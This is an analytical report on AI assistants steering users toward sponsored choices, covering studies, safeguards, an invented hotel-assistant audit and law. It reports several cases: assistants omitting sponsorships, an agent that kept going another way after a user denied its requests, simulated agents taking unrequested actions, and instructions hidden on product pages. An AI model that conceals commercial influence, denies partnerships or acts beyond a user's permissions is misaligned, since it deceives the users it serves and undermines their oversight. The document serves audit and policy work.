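The study also has evidence on endorsement, from conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs up than average. But ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that wasn't really hers. Some users regretted sending such messages immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

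People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept giving high ratings, perhaps because they still believed what Claude had told them and saw no reason to complain. An auditor who waits for people to express regret will therefore find some unwanted influence but miss people who are still mistaken.

Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why. Different people may have been using Claude or rating its answers, and people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The people who leave ratings also aren't a random sample.

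The larger limitation is that the study has no comparison. A friend might also have called the partner toxic, and the user might have sent an equally regrettable message without Claude's help. The study identifies the conversations where harm is most likely, but it can't show how many decisions Claude changed. Anthropic also examined its own product and used its own model to rate the conversations. It lists user interviews, analysis across several conversations and randomised trials as next steps.

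### Longer periods and higher stakes

The people in these trials talked to an agent once. Salvi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so a short conversation can have a lasting effect. But in that experiment, the AI argued openly against beliefs about facts. It doesn't show whether months of slightly favourable treatment can make someone like an airline. Anthropic's data from late 2024 to late 2025 doesn't show this either, because it tracks changes in rated conversations rather than in individual people.

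An auditor could test whether an assistant's influence lasts after people stop using it. She would randomly assign travellers to use either an assistant that favours one airline, Northline, or a balanced one for six months, then have everyone choose among real flights without an assistant. If 35% of the first group and 30% of the second pick Northline, the remaining effect is 5 percentage points. She could repeat the test a month later to see whether the effect fades.

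Such a trial would be expensive. By the usual formula, detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,374 people per group, and if 30% drop out, she has to recruit about 1,963 per group. People who dislike the steering may also be more likely to drop out, and the results from those who remain would then overstate its effect. She should therefore try to collect the final choice from everyone she recruited, including those who stopped using the assistant.

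Small stakes are harder to correct for, and they can distort the results in either direction. People may follow an agent more readily when they risk only a dull book. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up the books online, which removed one of a shopper's main defences. With a mortgage or a medical treatment, many people would check elsewhere or ask someone they trust. But a patient may find an agent's advice much harder to check than a reader does, and may have spent months learning to trust the agent. Real advertisers would also choose which people to target, whereas the bookshop promoted books at random.

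Researchers can't ethically push people towards a bad loan to see who takes it, so they use invented products, small bonuses and hypothetical decisions. Sabour and colleagues also screened out people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This precaution is sensible, but it excludes some of the people a manipulative agent could harm most.

Even a trial that admitted everyone would include few severely vulnerable people. Anthropic found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations. At that rate, a group of 400, the size of each group in the bookshop trial, would include only one or two such people, too few to affect the average much.

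## Weighing convenience, autonomy and transparency

An operator can try to protect users from steering by labeling paid content, explaining each recommendation or asking them to confirm every step. Each safeguard takes some of the time users hoped to save by using an agent, so whether it is worth having depends on how well it works and how much users gain by leaving decisions to the agent.

### The case for letting an agent decide

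People have limited attention, and many decisions aren't worth much of it. Suppose the traveller needs a hotel in Chicago and has time to read six listings carefully. Of 300 available hotels, 5% meet all her requirements, including a quiet room. If she reads six listings at random, the chance that at least one suits her is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. An agent that reads all 300 can give her six that do. It has hidden 294 hotels from her, but she now has more options that she would want. A booking site's filters would also improve her odds, but they wouldn't cover things like noise, which she would have to look for in the reviews.

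Salvi and colleagues, who ran the bookshop trial, mention other possible benefits. A conversation can help people put vague preferences into words, and an agent could warn them about misleading claims. They also cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. This suggests that these people find the help worth having, though it doesn't show that they choose well.

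Delegating can also be an exercise of autonomy. People who hire an accountant and never check the sums are no less autonomous for it. Similarly, the traveller may decide, on reflection, to spend half an hour preparing for her meeting rather than comparing hotels. Frankfurt's and Dworkin's tests of reflective endorsement apply to that decision as much as to the choice of a hotel. If she understands how the agent works and still wants it to choose, making her review every option imposes somebody else's view of which choices matter.

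Frequent checks can cancel the benefit of using an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 18 software practitioners described how they handle an agent's requests for permission to change files or run commands. One said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another felt that following the agent's reasoning too closely made him "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

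People who choose without an agent seldom deliberate carefully. A tired traveller who books the first result on a search page, where hotels can also pay for a higher position, hasn't exercised much autonomy either.

### Why the final click isn't enough

Companies and regulators often respond to worries about autonomous systems by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who approves what the system does or can stop it. For a recommendation, this usually means that the user makes the final choice, but the agent can still influence that choice through the options it shows. Suppose it finds 15 suitable hotels, three of which pay its operator, and shows the traveller only those three. She has no reason to ask for more because all three suit her, and whichever she picks, a paying hotel gets the booking. Asking her to confirm her choice would not change that.

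*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person "can independently see into the loop". It also cites research on anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before they form their own. A traveller who sees "the Alder, $190" first may judge every other hotel against it.

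The longer the traveller relies on the agent, the harder it may become for her to notice a bad recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues borrow the phrase "irony of automation" from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper to describe how the more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less able she is to take over when it fails. After three years of letting an agent book her hotels, the traveller may no longer know what a room in Chicago costs. This is a reasonable prediction rather than a finding about shoppers, since the paper's evidence comes mostly from writing, coding and older kinds of automation.

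Defenders of delegation can rightly reply that somebody has always chosen the options. Shops decide what to stock, and human travel agents earn commissions. Filtering is therefore not the problem in itself. The traveller can let an agent search for hotels and rank them by criteria she chooses. Most arguments for delegation assume that the agent applies her criteria, while most objections concern agents that apply someone else's.

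People still disagree about whether she must be able to check this herself. The accountant's client doesn't check, but can rely on professional rules and on penalties for breaking them. If AI agents had similar duties and independent auditors tested them, the traveller would have a much better reason to trust an agent she never checks.

### Labels and explanations

A label is the least intrusive safeguard because it takes up only one line on the screen, but it is also one of the weakest on its own. In the bookshop trial, labels and a warning had no statistically detectable effect on what people chose. However, AI shopping agents in a mock shop were less likely to choose products marked as sponsored.

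Explanations take longer to read, and they can make people too trusting. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, right or wrong, without improving joint decisions by people and AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) suggests this happens because people can treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and look no further. An operator that adds a paragraph about the Alder's rooftop bar may therefore sell more rooms at the Alder, whether or not it is the best hotel for the traveller.

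Some kinds of explanation seem to help more. *Is That Clear?* also cites studies in which people relied less on a model that expressed uncertainty in the first person, and were better at spotting flawed claims when they had to answer questions about those claims. In other research, people relied less on bad advice when checking it was more worthwhile. An explanation can make checking easier by naming the best rejected option and saying why it was rejected. If the traveller is told "The Birch is $40 cheaper but a mile further away", she can verify that in seconds and disagree with the choice.

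### Confirmation steps and tired users

Confirmation steps work only if people read them. After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. When agents show their reasoning, 42.1% sometimes skip it or read less of it because they are tired, short of time or faced with too much text. One developer who had three hours to deliver some work said they told the agent to generate it and did not read anything.

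Respondents described their own habits, so the true figures may be less flattering. They are also volunteers who work with software. An ordinary traveller has less training, though a hotel booking is easier to read than a list of commands.

Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. This could mean that people click without thinking, or that about 93% of the requests are fine. A researcher can tell the difference only by including some requests that a careful user would refuse.

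An invented calculation shows what checking costs and what it finds. An agent makes 200 small decisions a week for a household, such as which groceries to order and which delivery to accept. Checking each for 20 seconds would take 67 minutes. Checking a random 20 would take less than seven minutes. If each decision has a 5% chance of being steered, the chance that a sample of 20 includes at least one steered decision is

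1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A person who always recognised steering would find a case in 64% of weeks. But in the bookshop trial, detection accuracy under active persuasion was only 17.9%. If she recognises steering at that rate, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.179)²⁰ = 16%

She would then need about six weeks on average to find her first case. To get back to a 64% chance of finding at least one each week, she would have to check about 114 decisions, which takes 38 minutes. Even if she checked all 200, she would recognise fewer than two of the ten steered decisions in an average week.

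The 17.9% is only a rough substitute for a recognition rate, because it combines noticing bias with naming the right books, and a grocery order isn't a conversation about novels. The result still depends almost entirely on the number of checks multiplied by the recognition rate, which suggests that a clearer display that doubled the recognition rate would help as much as doubling the number of checks, without taking more of her time. Spot checks are also better at revealing steering than at removing it. Finding one steered order gives her a reason to look at the rest, but it leaves most of that week's steering in place.

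### Forcing people to think

If people click through confirmations, a designer can make them think before they accept the answer. Zana Buçinca and co-authors tested this approach in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. According to Ghosh and colleagues, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

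Later tests with language models have been less encouraging. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an assistant produced a plan and a draft. The researchers planted an error in three of the tasks. Before assessing the assistant's work, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would change if one step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

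People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted it most often. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed reliably from the people who had no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than having no questions. So it isn't clear that either exercise helps, though participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful than looking for assumptions.

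*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six other obstacles with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One chatbot required a prompt of at least 20 words, another made users draft their own answer before it replied, and a third blurred its reply unless they held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys at once. All six increased workload and time taken, but made people feel that the finished text was more their own. Effects on what people remembered were less consistent.

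The blurred reply may have increased that feeling because nobody can copy text with both hands busy, so people had to write more themselves. A traveller who holds down four keys to read about the Alder has nothing to write. She might feel more responsible for a choice that the agent made for her, which would be worse than no safeguard. For recommendations, it seems more promising to have her state what she wants before she sees any hotels, so that she can compare the answer with it.

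### Rules that the user sets

People can set rules for an agent in advance instead of approving its actions one at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated agent that tried to take 18 actions during a day of email and travel. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

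One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and asked the user about the rest. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | User approves everything | Model decides when to ask | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
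| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Permission requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and requests | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules offered the least protection, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set. This sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. People in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yet their ratings of how much control they had didn't differ reliably from those in the other groups. Yan's results don't explain why people with rules approved more. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already dealt with the bad requests.

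The comparison has weaknesses. Assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan put some later recruits only in the rules group to make the groups more equal in size. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group with the model was no longer statistically reliable. Some people probably also wanted the lounge pass, even though they hadn't requested it. Still, the result would favor a seller. When the agent asked, 19 of 31 people in the rules group approved the pass, compared with 11 of 34 in the group that reviewed every action individually.

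The rules also need software to interpret them. In a separate test where a language model sorted tools into categories, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the failures to 11% but raised the share of harmless tools that caused an interruption to 7%.

Rules about what the agent should look for may work better than rules about when it should ask. A rule such as "the cheapest refundable room within a mile of my meeting" leaves the agent little freedom to favour the Alder, and an auditor can check whether it complied. But the traveller must know in advance what she wants. A strict price limit would exclude an excellent hotel that costs $5 more, so the agent should be able to mention near misses and say which rule they break.

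### Keeping the adviser away from the ads

The safeguards so far depend on the user noticing something or doing some work. An operator can avoid this by having a model write the answer without information about sponsors and a separate system place an ad beside it. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes leaving the answer unchanged as a way to keep the operator's revenue separate from the information people use to decide. OpenAI says ChatGPT works roughly this way.

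Separation requires almost no attention from users, but it costs the operator money. In the bookshop trial, a chatbot that argued for sponsored books sold more than twice as many of them as one that only placed them first. An operator that adopts separation gives up that advantage, and may have to charge for the service or show more ads.

Keeping commercial details from the model can also hide useful facts from the traveller. If the Alder offers a 30% discount through the operator, she won't learn of it from a model that has no data on commercial partners. The operator can solve this by giving the model the discounted price and withholding the commission, since only the price matters to her.

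Separation leaves other routes of influence open, such as tailored web pages and training that rewards sales. Users also can't verify it, because an answer from a separated system may look the same as one from a system that slightly favours sponsors. An auditor, however, can test separation by switching ads on and off, but no single test can show that a tired user will read a label.

### Logs without a way to object

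If the traveller can't check everything beforehand, she needs a way to correct mistakes afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for both kinds of protection in 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers. They found that it is much easier to learn what an agent did than how to stop or challenge it.

| What the document clearly describes | Documents out of 63 |
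|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| A trace of what the agent did | 37 |
| A checkpoint before an action with consequences | 6 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for someone to contest an action | 1 |

Only one document clearly described a way to contest an action, and it was about AI design in general, not a running agent. Many others mentioned such protections vaguely. For instance, 38 partly described some form of recovery.

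One researcher classified most or all of the documents, and the method can't detect controls that a company keeps private. A paper about a new coding agent also wouldn't normally need to describe a complaints procedure. So the counts show how rarely an outsider can find out about these protections, not how many agents lack them.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that being able to observe a system can become a substitute for holding anyone accountable. A log might show the traveller that her agent booked a non-refundable room at 9:14, but not who will review the decision or refund her. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 57.9% asked for a lasting record of what their agents had done, but a record helps only if someone reads it and can act on it.

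Refusing an agent's request doesn't always ensure that it does what the user wants either. After one of the practitioners had denied several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits he had set. Similarly, a traveller who rejects the Alder may want to rule out only that hotel or every hotel that pays for recommendations. If the agent offers only a "no" button, the traveller can't specify which.

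### What people say they prefer

People often like the influence that these safeguards are meant to limit. Tang and colleagues' participants rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly until they learned about the advertising. In Salvi and colleagues' study, the bookshop's customers enjoyed shopping with a chatbot more than with a search page, even when the chatbot was working for a sponsor. But they were no more confident that their book suited them, and no more likely to expect to read it.

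Ai and colleagues studied where people prefer ads to go. They took 258 conversations and inserted the same ad at the start of the answer, early in it, late in it or at the end, either unlabelled or marked as sponsored. People made 18,576 judgments, comparing two versions at a time on six questions, such as which read more naturally, which seemed less manipulative and which they preferred overall.

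Positions that made an ad easier to notice tended to be less popular overall. When the ad was labelled, people's preference shifted towards putting it at the end. An operator that followed these preferences would choose positions where people are less likely to notice the ad. That may be acceptable for a labelled ad below a finished answer, but for an unlabelled one it means that people are happiest when the ad is hardest to notice. Every version contained an ad, so the study can't show whether anyone would prefer an answer with an ad to one without.

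Ratings of safeguards have a similar problem, because people in both forced-reflection studies tended to prefer the less effective designs. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. Clicks aren't much better evidence than ratings. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long series of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so an agent that learns from them might wrongly infer that its user wants something when she has only stopped refusing it.

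Preferences still matter. Someone who can't afford a subscription may sensibly accept ads to get a free assistant, and an auditor has no authority to tell her she is wrong. But her preference carries much more weight if she knows what she is accepting and has an alternative. A better survey would show people answers to the same question with and without the sponsor's influence, tell them what an ad-free version costs, and ask which they want. Even an informed choice would cover only her own decisions. If she uses the agent to book hotels for her colleagues, they haven't agreed to let a sponsor influence the booking.

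### Stakes, reversibility and expertise

People already check an agent's requests more carefully when the risk is higher. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions, and 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to change or delete files or to gain greater privileges. Some interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action. Designers can support this habit by not interrupting people for trivial matters.

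A simple calculation can help decide when a check is worthwhile. It pays if

q × r × L > c

where q is the probability that the agent's decision is steered, r is the probability that the user recognises the steering, L is the loss she avoids by recognising it, and c is the cost of checking. If she values her time at $20 an hour, a 20-second check costs about 11 cents. With q at 5% and r at 17.9%, the check is worth making only if the avoidable loss is more than about $12. A steered choice of washing powder that costs her an extra 50 cents is nowhere near that. A hotel that costs $40 more than an equally good one is well above it.

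Reversibility changes L and the best time to check. If the traveller can cancel for free until the day before, she can correct a bad booking later and loses little by not checking now. If the room is non-refundable, she has to check before paying. Shi and DiFranzo recommend more evidence and more independent review for actions that are harder to repair. For a flight, they want a pause just before the purchase that shows the exact itinerary, the final price, the travellers affected and any restrictions. A prompt that asks only "Shall I proceed?" omits these details, which she needs to decide.

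The formula counts only losses that a person can put a value on. It leaves out the wrong that Susser and colleagues see in manipulation itself, regardless of how much the target loses. An operator therefore can't use the formula to justify small amounts of hidden steering by arguing that nobody would find them worth checking for.

Expertise mainly affects r. A frequent visitor to Chicago will notice an overpriced room that a first-time visitor may miss. Mitchell and colleagues stress that people need knowledge of a subject to step in when an automated system goes wrong, but they also cite evidence that experts rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field. Their example is an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. A cardiologist who asks about a skin condition could similarly know enough medicine to feel confident but too little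 to spot a slanted answer.

The hardest case is a high-stakes choice by someone with little expertise. Suppose a patient would recognise only 1% of steered treatment recommendations. By the formula, a 20-second check is still worth making if it could save her from a loss of more than about $222, and the harm from a poor treatment can easily exceed that. But she would miss 99% of steered recommendations, so telling her to check carefully offers almost no protection. She needs an operator that keeps sponsors from influencing the medical answer, and a doctor who forms an opinion before reading the agent's recommendation.

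## From test results to a finding and a remedy

An auditor who wants an operator to change its assistant has to state exactly what she found. She can make six claims about influence, listed here roughly in order of how hard they are to prove.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The output shifted | Recommendation rates from two periods, accounts or versions, with an interval around the difference | The cause of the shift |
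| This component caused it | The same requests with only that component removed | Whether anyone follows the advice |
| The stated reason omitted it | The number of answers that name the component, compared with the number of recommendations it caused | Whether the omission misled anyone |
| People's choices moved | A trial that randomly assigns people to versions with and without the component | Whether they knew, and whether they minded |
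| People were unaware | Questions put to both groups after they choose | Whether they lost anything |
| People were harmed | A comparison with what they would otherwise have chosen, judged by their own criteria | Whether anyone intended it or is liable |

The auditor can't infer any of these claims from the one before it. For example, an agent can change what people book while openly naming its partner, and people can lose money on a choice they knew somebody was pushing.

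### An invented audit of a hotel assistant

Suppose an assistant recommends hotels in Chicago, and its system prompt contains an instruction to favour partner hotels, including the Linden. The operator gives the auditor a test copy whose prompt she can edit. She sends 400 different requests to the original version and the same 400 to a version in which a neutral sentence replaces the instruction.

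The assistant recommends the Linden 208 times (52%) with the instruction and 124 times (31%) without it. The difference is 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 28. This supports the claims that the output shifted and that the instruction caused it. The 31% is a baseline and doesn't measure how often the Linden deserves a recommendation.

Only 24 of the 400 answers (6%) mention the partnership. The instruction accounts for about 84 of the recommendations of the Linden (208 − 124). Even if all 24 mentions were among those 84, the other 60 (71%) didn't mention the partnership. At the low end of the interval, the instruction accounts for only 57 recommendations, and at least 58% of them didn't mention it.

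She then recruits 1,200 people who are planning a trip to Chicago and randomly assigns 600 to each version. In the group without the instruction, 168 people (28%) choose the Linden, compared with 246 (41%) in the group with it. The increase is 13 percentage points, with an interval of about 8 to 18, so the instruction changed the choice of roughly 78 of the 600 people who used that version.

#### Who noticed, and who kept the Linden

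When the auditor asks about promotion, 72 people (12%) in the group with the instruction say they noticed some. Most of the other 88% hadn't been influenced by the assistant, so that figure doesn't measure how many people were influenced without realising it. In principle, all 72 could be among the 78 people whose choice changed.

She can learn more from the 246 people who chose the Linden. Suppose 30 of them (12%) reported noticing promotion. Even if all 30 were among the 78 who changed their choice, the other 48 (62% of the 78) changed theirs without reporting any. But if 10% of the group without the instruction also report promotion, the 12% may be little more than ordinary suspicion.

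She then tells people about the partnership and lets them switch hotels. Of the 246, 172 (70%) keep the Linden. The operator can't take this as evidence that people accept the instruction's influence, because about 168 of the 246 (68%) would have chosen the Linden anyway. If all 168 kept it, then nearly all of the other 78, whose choice the instruction changed, switched. But the total would be the same if all 78 kept it and 74 of the 168 switched.

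To narrow this down, she gives the same explanation to the 168 people who chose the Linden without the instruction. Suppose 17 of them (10%) switch. If people who would have chosen the hotel anyway react the same way in both groups, they account for about 17 of the 74 who switched in the first group. The other 57 had chosen the Linden because of the instruction, and they make up 73% of the 78. Because the 78 is itself uncertain, the true share could be anywhere from just over half to all of them.

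#### The finding

The auditor could write:

The instruction to favour partners raised the assistant's recommendations of the Linden from 31% to 52%. Most of the additional recommendations did not mention the partnership. In a trial, the instruction raised the share of travellers who chose the Linden from 28% to 41%. Most of the travellers it influenced probably did not notice any promotion, and more than half would probably have chosen differently if they had known.

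The finding covers one city, one partner and one version of the model. It also comes from a test copy, so she should send some of the requests through the public app to check whether travellers get similar answers. She hasn't shown that anyone was worse off, because she didn't compare the Linden's price and quality with those of the hotels people would otherwise have booked. She also hasn't shown that the operator meant to mislead travellers.

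### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions, following European Commission guidelines. The ban applies only if a company markets or uses an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

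The trial is good evidence that about 13% of travellers made a different decision. But a sound argument can also change decisions, so the auditor needs more evidence to show that the assistant impaired them. The missing disclosures help show this, as does the number of people who switched once they knew what had been left out. The operator could reply that anyone can compare hotels in a few minutes, and that the guidelines require a substantial impact rather than a minor influence.

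A label wouldn't automatically exempt the assistant from the ban. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, an introductory passage of the Act, the ban also covers techniques that people know about but can't control or resist. In this respect the Act is broader than the philosophical accounts that require manipulation to be hidden.

#### "Purposefully"

Lawyers reading the same guidelines disagree about whether the ban on manipulation requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets them as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm. DLA Piper (2025), summarising the draft guidelines, concludes that the ban doesn't require a human intention to deceive. The Future of Privacy Forum also thinks the ban can apply without an intention to harm, unless the manipulation is incidental and the company took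 suitable precautions.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an academic critique, argues that the word "purposefully" implies "absolute proof of manipulative purpose". If so, the ban would miss systems that mislead people with accurate statements when no one can prove a manipulative purpose.

The text partly supports the less demanding readings. It covers techniques with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and those words would add little if a company always had to intend the distortion. "Purposefully" must also mean something, but it could mean that the company chose the technique, not that it wanted the harm. The operator in the example chose to write the instruction and probably didn't want to harm anyone, so it would meet the condition on this reading but not on Privacy World's.

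The question is harder if nobody wrote an instruction and the model learned to favour the Linden from a reward for bookings. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) propose judging purpose by the system's behaviour, using Carroll and colleagues' measures of incentives, intent and covertness. They were writing about a draft, but the phrase "purposefully manipulative" is also in the final Act. Under their proposal, an auditor could provide evidence of purpose without an incriminating email. But a court may want to know what the company intended, which this test doesn't reveal.

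#### "Significant harm"

Suppose the travellers whose choice changed paid $25 more for an equally good room. That loss is real but hard to call significant. By contrast, ThePrint reports that the banned practices include AI-enabled designs that manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments".

If the operator has 100,000 such users and the assistant influences 13% of them, those users lose $325,000 in total. The guidelines list scale and cumulative effects as factors to consider, along with severity, vulnerability, duration and reversibility. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the effect on individuals must still be material and significant, so the total may not be enough.

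Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, makes a related objection about therapy chatbots. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but he doubts that it will prevent harm from months of conversations that each seem insignificant. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, asks in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for protection from unfair practices regardless of how much harm they cause. It also asks that businesses have to prove they comply once consumers raise a concern.

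The argument for a high threshold is that the AI Act bans these practices outright, so a low threshold could prohibit a lot of lawful persuasion, such as ordinary advertising, which also changes what people buy. This concern is reasonable when other laws cover the smaller cases. However "purposefully" is interpreted, the ban probably doesn't apply to the hotel assistant, because of the harm condition. An assistant that steered patients towards a worse drug at the same rate would be much more likely to meet that condition.

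None of these interpretations is final. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

### Consumer law in the EU and the United States

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the Linden case better. It bans misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices, and lists some practices that are always unfair, as the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* explains. A practice only has to be likely to influence an average consumer's decision, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone chose differently or suffered significant harm. The trial is therefore stronger evidence than the Directive requires.

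Hiding the commercial purpose of a practice can be a misleading omission. The practices listed as always unfair include giving search results without clearly disclosing that somebody paid for a higher ranking. A request for a hotel near a meeting is arguably a search, though the operator could argue that one recommendation in a paragraph isn't a list of results. The auditor also needs the contract to find out whether the Linden paid for its position or only gave the operator's customers a discount.

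In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or financial loss. For the Linden, the best evidence is that many people switched when they learned about the partnership, which shows that the missing fact mattered to them.

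Under the separate test for unfairness, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has long held that a small loss to each of many people can be substantial, so the $325,000 matters more here than under the AI Act. But a traveller who could easily have compared prices could probably have avoided the loss, so deception is the easier case to bring.

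There seems to be no published enforcement decision yet on a paid recommendation inside an AI agent's answer, so all of this is a prediction about how regulators and courts would apply general rules. A 2026 American appeal ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent Comet concerned the agent's access to Amazon's site, not paid recommendations. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the court lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The court held, on the evidence before it, that under a computer fraud law the user who directs the agent is the person accessing Amazon's systems.

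### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add rules for AI agents. It was still a proposal on 4 December, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) notes that there is no timetable. The act would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

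Article 26 would cover software that can conclude contracts for its user. On first use, people would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only certain purchases, or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the user had chosen. William Fry points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy things on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time.

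This article would cover the hotel assistant if it could book rooms, but apparently not if it only recommended them. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports, citing the law firm Bristows, that it is unclear whether a commission paid after a completed sale counts as payment for proposing the contract. If it doesn't count, and doesn't create a conflict of interest either, an operator could avoid the rule by changing when its partners pay.

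The requirement might also change less than its supporters hope. In the bookshop trial, most people still chose a sponsored book despite a warning and clear labels. A confirmation request after a persuasive recommendation could have a similarly small effect, though nobody has tested the wording the proposal would require.

Article 34 would let courts and authorities order companies to disclose evidence about how an online practice works, subject to protection for trade secrets. That evidence could include a system prompt, so the article could help auditors indirectly. Article 36 would let a company that is liable for an unfair practice recover money from business partners that contributed to it, so an operator might pass some of the cost to its model supplier. The ban on manipulative interfaces doesn't mention merchants who manipulate the agent, for example with instructions hidden on a product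 page.

### Developers' promises about steering

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets operators restrict and adjust what the model does but not turn it against the users it serves. It also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

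These rules allow ordinary business. A hotel chain's own assistant can recommend the chain's hotels, as anyone would expect. The difficult case is an assistant that presents itself as an independent adviser but has instructions to favour a partner, because a ban on the model's own agenda doesn't clearly cover the operator's agenda.

An auditor can test how far a model protects users by giving it three versions of the system prompt. The first tells it to recommend the Linden when no other hotel suits the user better, and a model can follow this and still serve its users. The second tells it to recommend the Linden even when a cheaper hotel suits the user better, while presenting itself as independent. The model should resist this instruction. The third tells it to deny the partnership if the user asks, which it should refuse to do.

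She should measure the recommendation rate under each prompt, ask directly about the partnership in half of the conversations, and count omissions separately from false denials. In the flight study, Claude 4.5 Opus nearly always left out the sponsorship, but it would have passed a test for lies alone.

A failure could also have legal consequences. If a company advertises that its assistant never steers users and the assistant does, the advertisement may be deceptive under Section 5. A developer could reply that its published rules describe what it is training the model to do and don't guarantee every answer. That reply is more convincing if the model fails occasionally than if it fails in half of all runs.

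### Remedies and re-tests

Each remedy changes something different, so the auditor has to choose a re-test to match.

| Remedy | Result that would show it worked | Influence that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | The Linden's share of recommendations falls to the neutral version's rate | Stored memories and preferences from training |
| Label the recommendation | More people recognise the promotion, and fewer choose the Linden because of it | The agent still favours the Linden |
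| Separate ads from answers | The answers stay the same when the auditor switches the partnership on and off | The ad beside the answer can still affect people |
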